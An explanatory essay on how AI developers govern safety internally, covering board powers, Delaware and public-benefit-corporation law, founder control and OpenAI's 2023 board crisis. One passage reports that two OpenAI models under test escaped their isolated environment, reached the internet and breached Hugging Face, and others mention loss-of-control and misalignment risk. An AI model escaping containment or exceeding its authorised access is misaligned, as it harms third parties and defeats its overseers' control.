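# How AI companies govern safety from the inside, and what responsible-AI programmes can and cannot do about extreme risk

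## Who decides whether an AI model is trained or released, and what would give safety weight in that decision?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some American states require these companies to disclose risks and report serious incidents, but each company mostly makes the key decisions itself: when to train a new model, when to let its own staff use it, when to sell it and when to withdraw it.

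It matters who decides whether an AI model is trained or released, because some of the people who build the models think they could do enormous harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the dangers include loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and that commercial incentives can make them worse. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the danger depends partly on whether a model's developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Companies use boards, committees, trusts and written safety policies to try to create that willingness from the inside.

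### Who does what in a company

Stockholders own the company. They elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, but do not otherwise run the company. The directors form the board, which hires and can fire the chief executive, approves the largest spending and oversees risk. Directors have a legal (fiduciary) duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its stockholders. The chief executive runs the business from day to day and makes every decision the board has not kept for itself, which is nearly all of them. A board committee is a small group of directors who look closely at one subject, such as the accounts, pay or safety, and report to the rest of the board. It has whatever powers the board gives it.

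Most directors do this part-time. They know what managers tell them plus whatever they think to ask about.

### One model, several decisions

The chief executive and the head of research usually approve a model's training run, within a budget that the board has agreed. But much of the decision is made earlier, when the company signs contracts for computing capacity. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A chief executive who has ordered that much capacity has a reason to use it. The company can still delay a run. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said that no particular incident lay behind the delay, according to *Anthropic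 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

During and after training, the company's own teams test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether it stays within its instructions. Research and safety managers choose the tests and decide what counts as a failure, and the chief executive may never hear about most of those choices. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and say that some earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make release inevitable. Testing can also cause harm. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026 two OpenAI models under test got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached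 Hugging Face, another AI company.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company uses its own model before or without releasing it publicly. Staff use the model for code and research, including research on its successor. A head of research or the chief executive usually gives permission, and outsiders may hear of it late or never. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment, meaning a model with aims its makers did not intend, is less likely to lead to catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company. The report also describes a separate review before internal deployment. Anthropic has limited staff use of a frontier model at least once while it tested further and strengthened its monitoring, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei wants a law requiring a risk assessment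 whenever a frontier developer starts to train a new model or to use it internally, as well as at launch, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

The public sees the decision to release a model, which the chief executive usually makes after hearing from the safety team. At some companies a board committee can step in. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) traced the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that by the end of November Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that the company's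 filters for catching misuse were not yet good enough.

Press accounts of the Anthropic announcement show how easily these decisions are confused. Johnson applied the six weeks to the model's release, while the Associated Press and Diario TI applied them to the start of pretraining, which fits the months Amodei gave. A company can hold back at one of these points and go ahead at another, so readers learn little from "Anthropic paused" or "OpenAI paused" unless the report names the decision.

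The last decision a developer can make about a model is to withdraw it. The chief executive would normally give the order, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off access quickly. This is no longer possible once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone may keep a copy. Governments sometimes force a withdrawal. In the summer of 2026, American export controls stopped two of Anthropic's newest models after a series of phone calls between officials and company executives, according to Actualno's *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души* (2026), a Bulgarian article that relays Politico's reporting.

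### Extreme risk and ordinary product harm

Extreme risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the company, and it differs from the harm that most firms' AI policies deal with.

If an employer sorts job applications with an AI tool that scores women lower, some women will lose jobs. But they can complain and sue, journalists can test the tool, the employer can cancel its contract, and the developer can release a fix and see complaints fall. If a model instead gives a small group with modest training the missing steps to make and spread a deadly pathogen, millions of people might die, hardly any of them the developer's customers. A fix would come too late, and no court could make the developer pay for more than a small fraction of the damage.

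The threshold for extreme risk is partly a matter of convention. OpenAI's guidelines of December 2023 defined "catastrophic" risk as "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or severe harm or death for many people, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions* reported. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to American lawmakers in 2026 sets the threshold at $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, wording that Actualno notes follows California's AI safety law, SB 53. The bill's financial threshold is lower than OpenAI's by a factor of a hundred or more, yet no AI incident that developers had reported by then had reached even that. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, although a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly called it an early warning of one route to loss of control.

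A company can count complaints about a biased hiring tool but has nothing comparable to count for a pandemic. Anyone who argues for holding a model back because of extreme risk must weigh test results and a forecast against a sales figure.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it must have in place before going further with a model that tests show has a dangerous capability. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, has a framework that requires it to restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of deployment safeguards, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also provides for risk reports and outside reviewers, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic says the purpose of its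 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* is to mitigate catastrophic risks.

A responsible-AI programme consists of the principles, review processes and staff that a firm uses to address harms such as bias, privacy breaches and misuse of its AI products. It naturally focuses on products and the people they affect, and its reviewers often first see a model after someone else has decided to train it.

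Job titles do not always reflect the division between responsible AI and frontier safety. At G42, the board that oversees frontier models consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42's framework 90% for having a risk committee of managers that meets regularly, but 0% for naming an owner for each key risk, as the company had named none.

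### Five powers

A safety team, committee or trust can hold any of five powers over a key decision.

1. **To be informed.** The body sees the test results and the plans. Since April 2026 Anthropic's policy has required regular briefings for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust, which can also ask for outside review of the company's risk reports.
2. **To advise.** The body recommends and somebody else decides. OpenAI's 2023 guidelines gave this role to an internal advisory group, which sent its recommendations to the chief executive and the board.
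3. **To delay.** The body can hold a decision up for a time. In 2024 OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee, then made up of directors, could hold off a launch over safety concerns, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator forms an "independent" safety board*. A hold with no end date is pretty much a veto, so the time limit matters a lot.
4. **To veto.** The body can stop the decision outright. Under the 2023 guidelines OpenAI's executives decided on releases and the board could reverse them.
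5. **To remove.** The body can dismiss the people who decide, or the directors who appoint them. Anthropic's trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

A person or body can hold one of these powers without the others. For example, a trust that can remove directors may have no right to read a test report, and a head of safety who reads every report may be unable to stop a model from being trained or released.

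### A release dispute

Suppose a developer called Harrow has finished a model, and its chief executive wants to launch it next Tuesday, the same day as a rival's launch. The safety team wants six more weeks because it is unsure how to interpret the results of its biology tests. In a few trials, the model gave better help with a dangerous experiment than anyone expected, and the team can't yet tell whether the filters would stop a persistent user.

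The chief executive's case isn't silly. Customers who sign with the rival may stay there, the rival's model will be on sale whatever Harrow does, and the odd results may turn out to be nothing. Six weeks is also a realistic amount to fight over. Amodei called a delay of that length "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI reported. (Investors do not always punish one. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of its announcement, though a single day's trading, eleven days after the company's stock-market debut, is thin evidence of anything.)

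Now give Harrow a safety committee and vary only its power.

If the committee has only a right to be informed, it reads the results on Monday and Harrow launches eight days later. Knowing the results is still useful, because members can resign or raise their concerns with a director, and nobody can claim afterwards that the company didn't know. But Harrow takes the six weeks only if the chief executive reconsiders.

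If the committee has a right to advise, it recommends waiting, and the chief executive has to hear its case. They might compromise by launching Harrow on Tuesday with most biology questions blocked. The chief executive might agree to the full six-week delay if they were already undecided, but will launch anyway if they had made up their mind.

A power to delay a launch is certain to change the date, but whether it changes anything else depends on how long the delay can last. Suppose the tests take six weeks and the committee can hold the launch for only two. When the hold runs out, the tests are a third done, a rival has launched first, and the chief executive has to decide with slightly better evidence while customers are already leaving. If the committee can hold the launch for six weeks, the tests finish and the argument is at least about their results.

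If the committee has a veto, Harrow cannot launch until it agrees, so the team should get its six weeks. But the pressure that fell on the chief executive now falls on the committee's members, and they may give in by Tuesday if the chief executive picked them or can replace them. A veto that covers only release also lets Harrow's engineers keep using the model throughout. That may be tolerable if the worry is what outside customers could do with the model in biology, but if the worry is misalignment, it could leave most of the danger in place.

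A committee with the power to remove directors cannot block the launch itself. It can replace the directors, who can then replace the chief executive, but eight days is very little time for that. Most of the effect comes beforehand, because a chief executive who expects to lose the job over a reckless launch will probably grant the six weeks without resisting. One who thinks the committee would never use this power has less to fear from it than from a veto. OpenAI's board did dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he soon returned to the job and the board's membership changed.

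Rosenbacke and colleagues set a stricter standard for control than the Harrow case suggests. They say it requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to stop something while stopping still helps. Warning, auditing, publishing and recommending do not meet that standard, and neither does a committee with a veto that first sees the results on the morning of the launch, because it lacks the time. They also treat a power to stop as a mere claim if nobody has used or tested it. That seems slightly too strict, because an unused veto can still make the chief executive cautious in advance. They partly concede this, since the figure they would most like companies to publish is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything.

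Real companies combine these powers in odd ways. It is unclear whether structures inside a company can change its key decisions enough to stop or delay a model that would otherwise have been trained or launched on schedule. It is also unclear whether the responsible-AI programmes of large for-profit firms reduce extreme risk at all. A programme could catch many products that are biased or leak data without reducing the chance of a catastrophe, if only because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people the firm never deals with.

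## What do company law and ownership let directors do for safety?

Directors get their powers and duties from the law of the state where their company is incorporated. OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, chose Delaware. H2O's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, part of an open law casebook, sets out the standard that Delaware directors should promote the company's value for the benefit of its stockholders. Judges review directors' decisions much more leniently than this standard suggests, which leaves boards a lot of room, even to hold back a profitable model.

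### What an ordinary board may already do

A stockholder who thinks the directors have wasted the company's money can sue them. The court will usually apply the business judgment rule. If the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome, the judge considers only whether their decision was rational, not whether it was good.

Suppose Harrow, the invented developer whose safety team wants six more weeks of testing, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. The delay will cost $400 million. The directors read the biology results, hear the chief executive's objections and vote to wait, and a stockholder sues. The directors can answer that a disaster traced to the model would ruin Harrow, and that even a scare would drive away customers and bring in regulators. The stockholder would almost certainly lose. An ordinary board can therefore accept very large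 costs for safety if it can tie them to the company's own interest, which isn't hard to do when the worry is that a product might kill people.

But the rule protects a launch on Tuesday equally well, and no Delaware judge would make the directors calculate the expected losses to stockholders or to society. Suppose the launch carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, more than twice the cost of waiting. If Harrow is worth $500 billion, however, its stockholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $50 million, less than the cost of waiting. A board that counts only stockholders' money should therefore launch, even though waiting would be better for society as a whole.

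The best-known limit on this freedom comes from *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court. eBay had bought 28.4% of craigslist, the classified-advertising site, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest and controlled the board. In 2008 they staggered the directors' elections so that eBay could not elect a director by itself, issued new shares, and adopted a "poison pill", which makes it ruinously expensive for an unwelcome buyer to acquire more stock. They said the pill would stop eBay from one day buying control from their heirs and abandoning the site's public-service mission.

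The court upheld the staggered elections but struck down the pill and the share issue. It held that pursuing other people's interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders", but in the same passage it said it would not question rational judgments about how charity or higher wages might eventually pay off. It applied a stricter test to the pill than to the staggered elections because directors can use a pill to protect their own jobs. A decision to delay a launch would normally get the more lenient test. Boards therefore have more room to act on safety than many commentators' reading of the case implies. As *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) recounts, they took it to mean that a for-profit company may lawfully aim only at stockholders' wealth.

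So *eBay* matters mainly to directors who openly disclaim any benefit to stockholders, and to directors who resist a takeover. A takeover bid could easily arise at an AI developer. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter. He said Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. By that reasoning, an AI developer's directors could be obliged to accept a similarly high offer from a rival with no interest in safety.

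### What changes in a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is meant to solve that problem. It is a for-profit company, but under sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* its board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A PBC's directors could turn down a rich bidder because they think the bidder would be reckless with the company's models, and they could record that reason in the minutes.

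The duty to balance is real but very weak. Section 365(b) treats directors as having met it if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test close to the business judgment rule. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict over how to strike the balance, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director with a fortune in Anthropic stock can therefore normally vote on whether to launch its next model. Without a conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when determining directors' liability, unless the charter provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware companies can, and usually do, excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness alone.

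Under section 365(b), directors also owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Anthropic's purpose names humanity, but people cannot sue to enforce it just because they are meant to benefit. Someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary claim for damages afterwards. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and section 367 requires them to hold enough stock, alone or together, on the day they file.

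To bring a case against an unlisted company, shareholders must together hold 2% of the outstanding shares. Anthropic's offering price in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and 2% of that is $30 billion. (The true figure is a little lower, since the valuation included employees' stock options and restricted shares.) Hardly anyone outside the company's founders and largest backers could have met that test. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so going public cut the required holding by a factor of about 15,000. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each could bring a case.

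This minimum holding is still a stricter requirement than an ordinary corporation's stockholders face. Delaware sets no minimum for them when they sue on the company's behalf, according to another H2O casebook. Winning would be harder than getting into court, because a group of worried stockholders would have to show that Anthropic's directors were uninformed or conflicted, or had made a choice that no sensible person would approve. A board that had read the test results and argued about them for an afternoon would be quite safe. Stockholders are also poorly suited to protecting a public purpose, because those who care most about their returns have the least reason to complain about a profitable launch.

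Section 366 requires a PBC to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company's charter or bylaws may add stricter rules, such as requiring it to publish the report or have an outsider certify its performance. The charter may also say that a failure to balance competing interests can count as disloyalty. A developer that wanted outsiders to take its PBC status more seriously could start with these options, which the statute already provides.

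*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that some scholars think the public benefit corporation (PBC) form is nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that considers people other than shareholders. That seems right when a board delays a launch, but not when it sells the company. In either case, the PBC form lets a board consider those people but doesn't make it do anything it would rather not do. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

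### Would the duty of oversight reach extreme risk?

Directors can also be liable for failing to pay attention. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a law firm's guide for boards, traces this liability to the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for bringing the company's main risks to the board, and must not consciously ignore what it reports. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that failing in this duty is a breach of loyalty, so a company can't excuse its directors from paying damages for it. But stockholders have to show something like a total failure to try, and for two decades they nearly always lost.

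*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 Delaware Supreme Court decision, gave directors' duty of oversight more force. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. A stockholder sued, alleging that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure for managers to pass on alarming test results. The directors pointed out that the company regularly dealt with food inspectors. The court said food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and it let the case go ahead because dealing with inspectors didn't show any effort by the board itself.

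The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem. The judge allowed the main claims to proceed, and the directors' insurers settled for $237.5 million. The money went to Boeing, not to the victims' families, because stockholders bring these suits on the company's behalf.

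The safety of its models is probably as critical to a frontier developer's mission as anything else. But food and aircraft are heavily regulated, and Delaware judges have been most willing to find a breach of oversight where a company broke the law. They have been reluctant to punish boards for missing a business risk, however large. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to attack its customers. The court gave weight to the stockholders' failure to identify a law the company had broken.

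Suppose Harrow's model later helps someone start an epidemic, and that Harrow broke no law by releasing it. If the board had never asked for a report on dangerous capabilities, stockholders would have a decent argument under *Marchand*, though a judge might still call the danger a business risk. If a safety committee received the odd biology results and nobody opened them, stockholders would have to prove that the directors knowingly ignored the warning, which is difficult without a legal violation. If the directors read the results, debated them and launched anyway, stockholders probably have no claim. Gadinis argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) that company law already regulates AI, but on his account the oversight duty requires directors to pay attention and lets them decide what to conclude.

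The duty probably does most of its good before any disaster. Akin Gump warns that AI regulation is too patchy to give directors a compliance baseline that would assure them they had done enough, and that scattered oversight lower down in the company is not enough. Lawyers who give this advice push boards to set up committees and ask for regular reports, which helps with the power to be informed and gives a cautious director an excuse to keep asking questions. State incident-reporting laws could strengthen the duty, since a board that knowingly let its company hide an incident would be ignoring a breach of law.

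### Who holds the votes

If the law mostly lets directors decide how much to do for safety, it matters a great deal who chooses them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory, which they call amoral drift, of why well-meaning companies with many small stockholders come to behave badly.

A company might trade at $100 a share because it forgoes some profitable but harmful business. A bidder who plans to take up that business offers $120. A woman with 100 shares would gain $2,000 by selling. She would pay $5,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone, but the chance that her shares settle the outcome is perhaps one in a million. Refusing to sell is therefore worth only half a cent to her in harm prevented, so she sells. The other stockholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins even if most of them would have preferred the company to avoid the harmful business.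 Directors who foresee this take up the business themselves to keep the share price high and deter bidders. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise profit, so the same thing can happen without a bidder.

Their remedies all take power away from ordinary stockholders: charter provisions that forbid the harmful business, shares with extra votes for a founder, or a board that outsiders can't easily replace. Anthropic has used versions of the last two, with a special share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on certain matters and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's offering documents call the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The best case for founder control is that a founder who believes a model is dangerous can hold it back without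 worrying about a hostile bid or angry stockholders at the annual meeting.

Founder control can also let a company refuse stockholders who want more safety. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes, through shares with ten votes each, while owning a much smaller part of the company, and nobody can replace its directors against his wishes. For years activist stockholders tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The case concerns product harm, and many of the other stockholders may well have agreed with Zuckerberg, but it counts against the assumption that investor pressure always pushes towards recklessness.

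xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how easily a founder can discard a legal form. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a PBC and it had dropped that status by May 2024, the same year in which he sued OpenAI for betraying its nonprofit mission. The public learned of the change only in 2025, from press reports. Delaware wouldn't have made it much harder. Its PBC statute sets no special vote for leaving, so the board can propose the change and a majority of the voting stock can approve it, unless the charter demands more. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 and has since gone public, with voting power concentrated in Musk. Anyone who buys SpaceX shares to influence how it trains AI models gets a stake in a rocket business and very little say over either.

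After Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, of a kind that nonprofits use, so that Google alone would not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it, as The Wall Street Journal reported that May. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, which remains a unit inside the company. A wholly owned subsidiary has one stockholder, which can replace the subsidiary's directors at any time. DeepMind's founders had scientific prestige and the option of leaving, but that wasn't enough to get them legal autonomy after the sale. A laboratory that wants such protection should probably secure it before agreeing to a sale.

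### Can better structures fix this?

The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. Hart and Zingales worried about scattered stockholders in listed companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they designed their structures. The real pressure came from what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold a stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. An unhappy ordinary investor can sell, but a few hundred researchers can quit and a cloud supplier can cut off the company's computing power. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft and the board gave way. Three months later, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

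The chapter describes its account of that week as partly speculation, and employees may have had other reasons to want Altman back, such as loyalty or anger at a board that barely explained itself. But the mechanism is plausible, and no arrangement of voting rights removes it. Anthropic now faces both kinds of pressure, since it has public stockholders as well as employees and suppliers with large stakes. Its founders' votes and its trust should keep out a hostile bidder, but they do nothing to stop a research team from leaving.

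The chapter discusses paying staff partly in shares that depend on the company's safety record, but identifies two difficulties. Whoever measures safety would control everyone's pay, and shares that vest in three years cannot reflect a danger that may appear in ten. The chapter also discusses bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals. These would let the company pay people in cash instead of stock, but the chapter suggests that too few investors would buy them.

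Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that people appointed to guard a mission may do too little, but warn that guardians who answer to nobody may also do too much and wreck both the mission and the investment. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company's Israeli licensee would lose its licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. Unilever then gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling permanently, the reverse of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023 and prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the trust.

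This evidence comes from two cases, one of which involves an ice cream company. Fried and Reiter also link that dispute to billions in lost market value at Unilever and its chief executive's departure, though Unilever had other troubles at the time, including a failed bid for a large consumer-health business. And a loss to investors isn't a failure for the public if it brings enough safety. Their point about backfiring is harder to dismiss, because guardians who act clumsily can lose the power to act again. But the remedy they favour would leave the guardians weakest when safety costs investors most.

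Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that any internal structure is enough to control catastrophic risk from AI. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises his argument, made after Altman's return, that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. He thinks good governance can help for a while but cannot replace public control in the long run. In November 2026, he and Kevin Frazier discussed Anthropic's offering documents in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* and asked what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

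Defenders of the PBC and of founder control can reply that public control of that kind barely exists yet, and that until it does, a board with legal protection for refusing is better than one without it. That's true, and Tallarita's argument allows for it. But relying on such a board makes safety depend on who sits on it and who can replace them. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, also argues that outside regulation remains essential to how companies use AI, and warns against letting companies undermine it. The business judgment rule would normally also protect a board's decision to lobby against a safety law.

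## Can a nonprofit parent hold a company to its safety mission? The case of OpenAI

Putting a charity in charge of a company should protect safety better than making it a benefit corporation, whose directors have only a weak duty to balance stockholders' interests with others. A charity has no stockholders, so nobody can buy control of it or vote out its directors when profits fall. The directors serve its stated purpose, and if they think a model is too dangerous to sell, they can hold it back without showing that this will eventually be profitable. OpenAI has had a version of this arrangement since 2019. Its board once used its strongest power and removed the chief executive, but he was soon reinstated.

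### From charity to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outdo people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. A charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue its directors, so the state's attorney general represents them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

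In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to stop competing just when winning seemed most valuable. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI to qualify, and it has never announced that one does.

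Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn a capped return, which for the first round was at most 100 times the investment. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and most directors could not hold a financial stake in it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later without getting a vote on the board.

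The protection for safety lay in the board's control of the company. The cap on investors' returns probably did little to make ordinary launches more cautious, because until investors reached a hundredfold return, they gained from extra profit as they would in any other company.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, were two of them. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Together, these four could dismiss the chief executive without giving a reason, and neither investors nor employees could overrule or replace them.

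On Friday 17 November the other directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, heard the news only minutes before the public did.

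Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Talks failed on Sunday night, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, to replace Murati. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 staff eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and one of its executives promised to match their pay. According to the letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A charity's board can defend that position, and it might even be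 right if the company had become dangerous, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

Those savings were large. Investors had already begun arranging the employee share sale when Altman was dismissed. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, though it went through three months later. An employee with $2 million of stock to sell had a strong reason to want Altman back, apart from any loyalty to him.

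Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced an agreement under which Altman returned as chief executive and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also became a director. Altman had to accept an outside investigation, and he did not regain his own board seat until March 2024, when OpenAI also added three new directors.

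The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation and found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI published a summary of these findings but not the report.

Toner's later account makes trust and safety harder to separate. She said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not rely on being properly informed, and would have had trouble overseeing the safety of any model.

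### Weak structure or poor process?

The Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift supports the view that the board's formal power had little practical effect. Nobody could force the directors out, but they gave way because they would otherwise have been running a company with almost no staff.

A rival reading is that dismissing Altman was reasonable but the directors handled it badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a rushed timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They also chose an interim chief executive who soon backed his return. Many boards have dismissed popular founders without losing the support of nine-tenths of their staff. OpenAI's board might have kept most of its staff on side if it had spent a month documenting its complaints, sounded out Microsoft and found a successor whom employees respected.

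Toner says the directors kept quiet because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. That is plausible, and it means the board rushed partly because it was weak. A fair hearing would have given Altman more time to organise his supporters. But this explains only the secrecy before the dismissal. Once Altman knew on Friday afternoon, the directors could still have told staff what he had done, but they mostly didn't, and by Monday the staff had made up their minds.

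So poor process probably explains why the board lost so quickly and completely, though it was OpenAI's structure that made the employees' consent necessary. We can't tell from one episode how a well-prepared board would have fared.

The episode is also weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a dangerous model, because the directors were not trying to stop a launch. Suppose they had shown employees alarming test results and asked for six more weeks. The employees could have agreed without losing their chief executive or their share sale, and some of the safety researchers would presumably have sided with the board. A board can delay one model much more easily than it can dismiss a chief executive, because a dismissal puts so much at stake for everybody else. OpenAI later gave a committee of directors roughly that power to delay.

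### The recapitalisation of October 2025

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to Altman's removal and return. Investors also wanted the restructuring. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that, according to press reports, let them ask for the money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years.

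OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the terms. Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also reviewed the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. That month, replying to a petition against its plans, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that it was fully complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so. Both attorneys general allowed a revised plan to proceed in October 2025.

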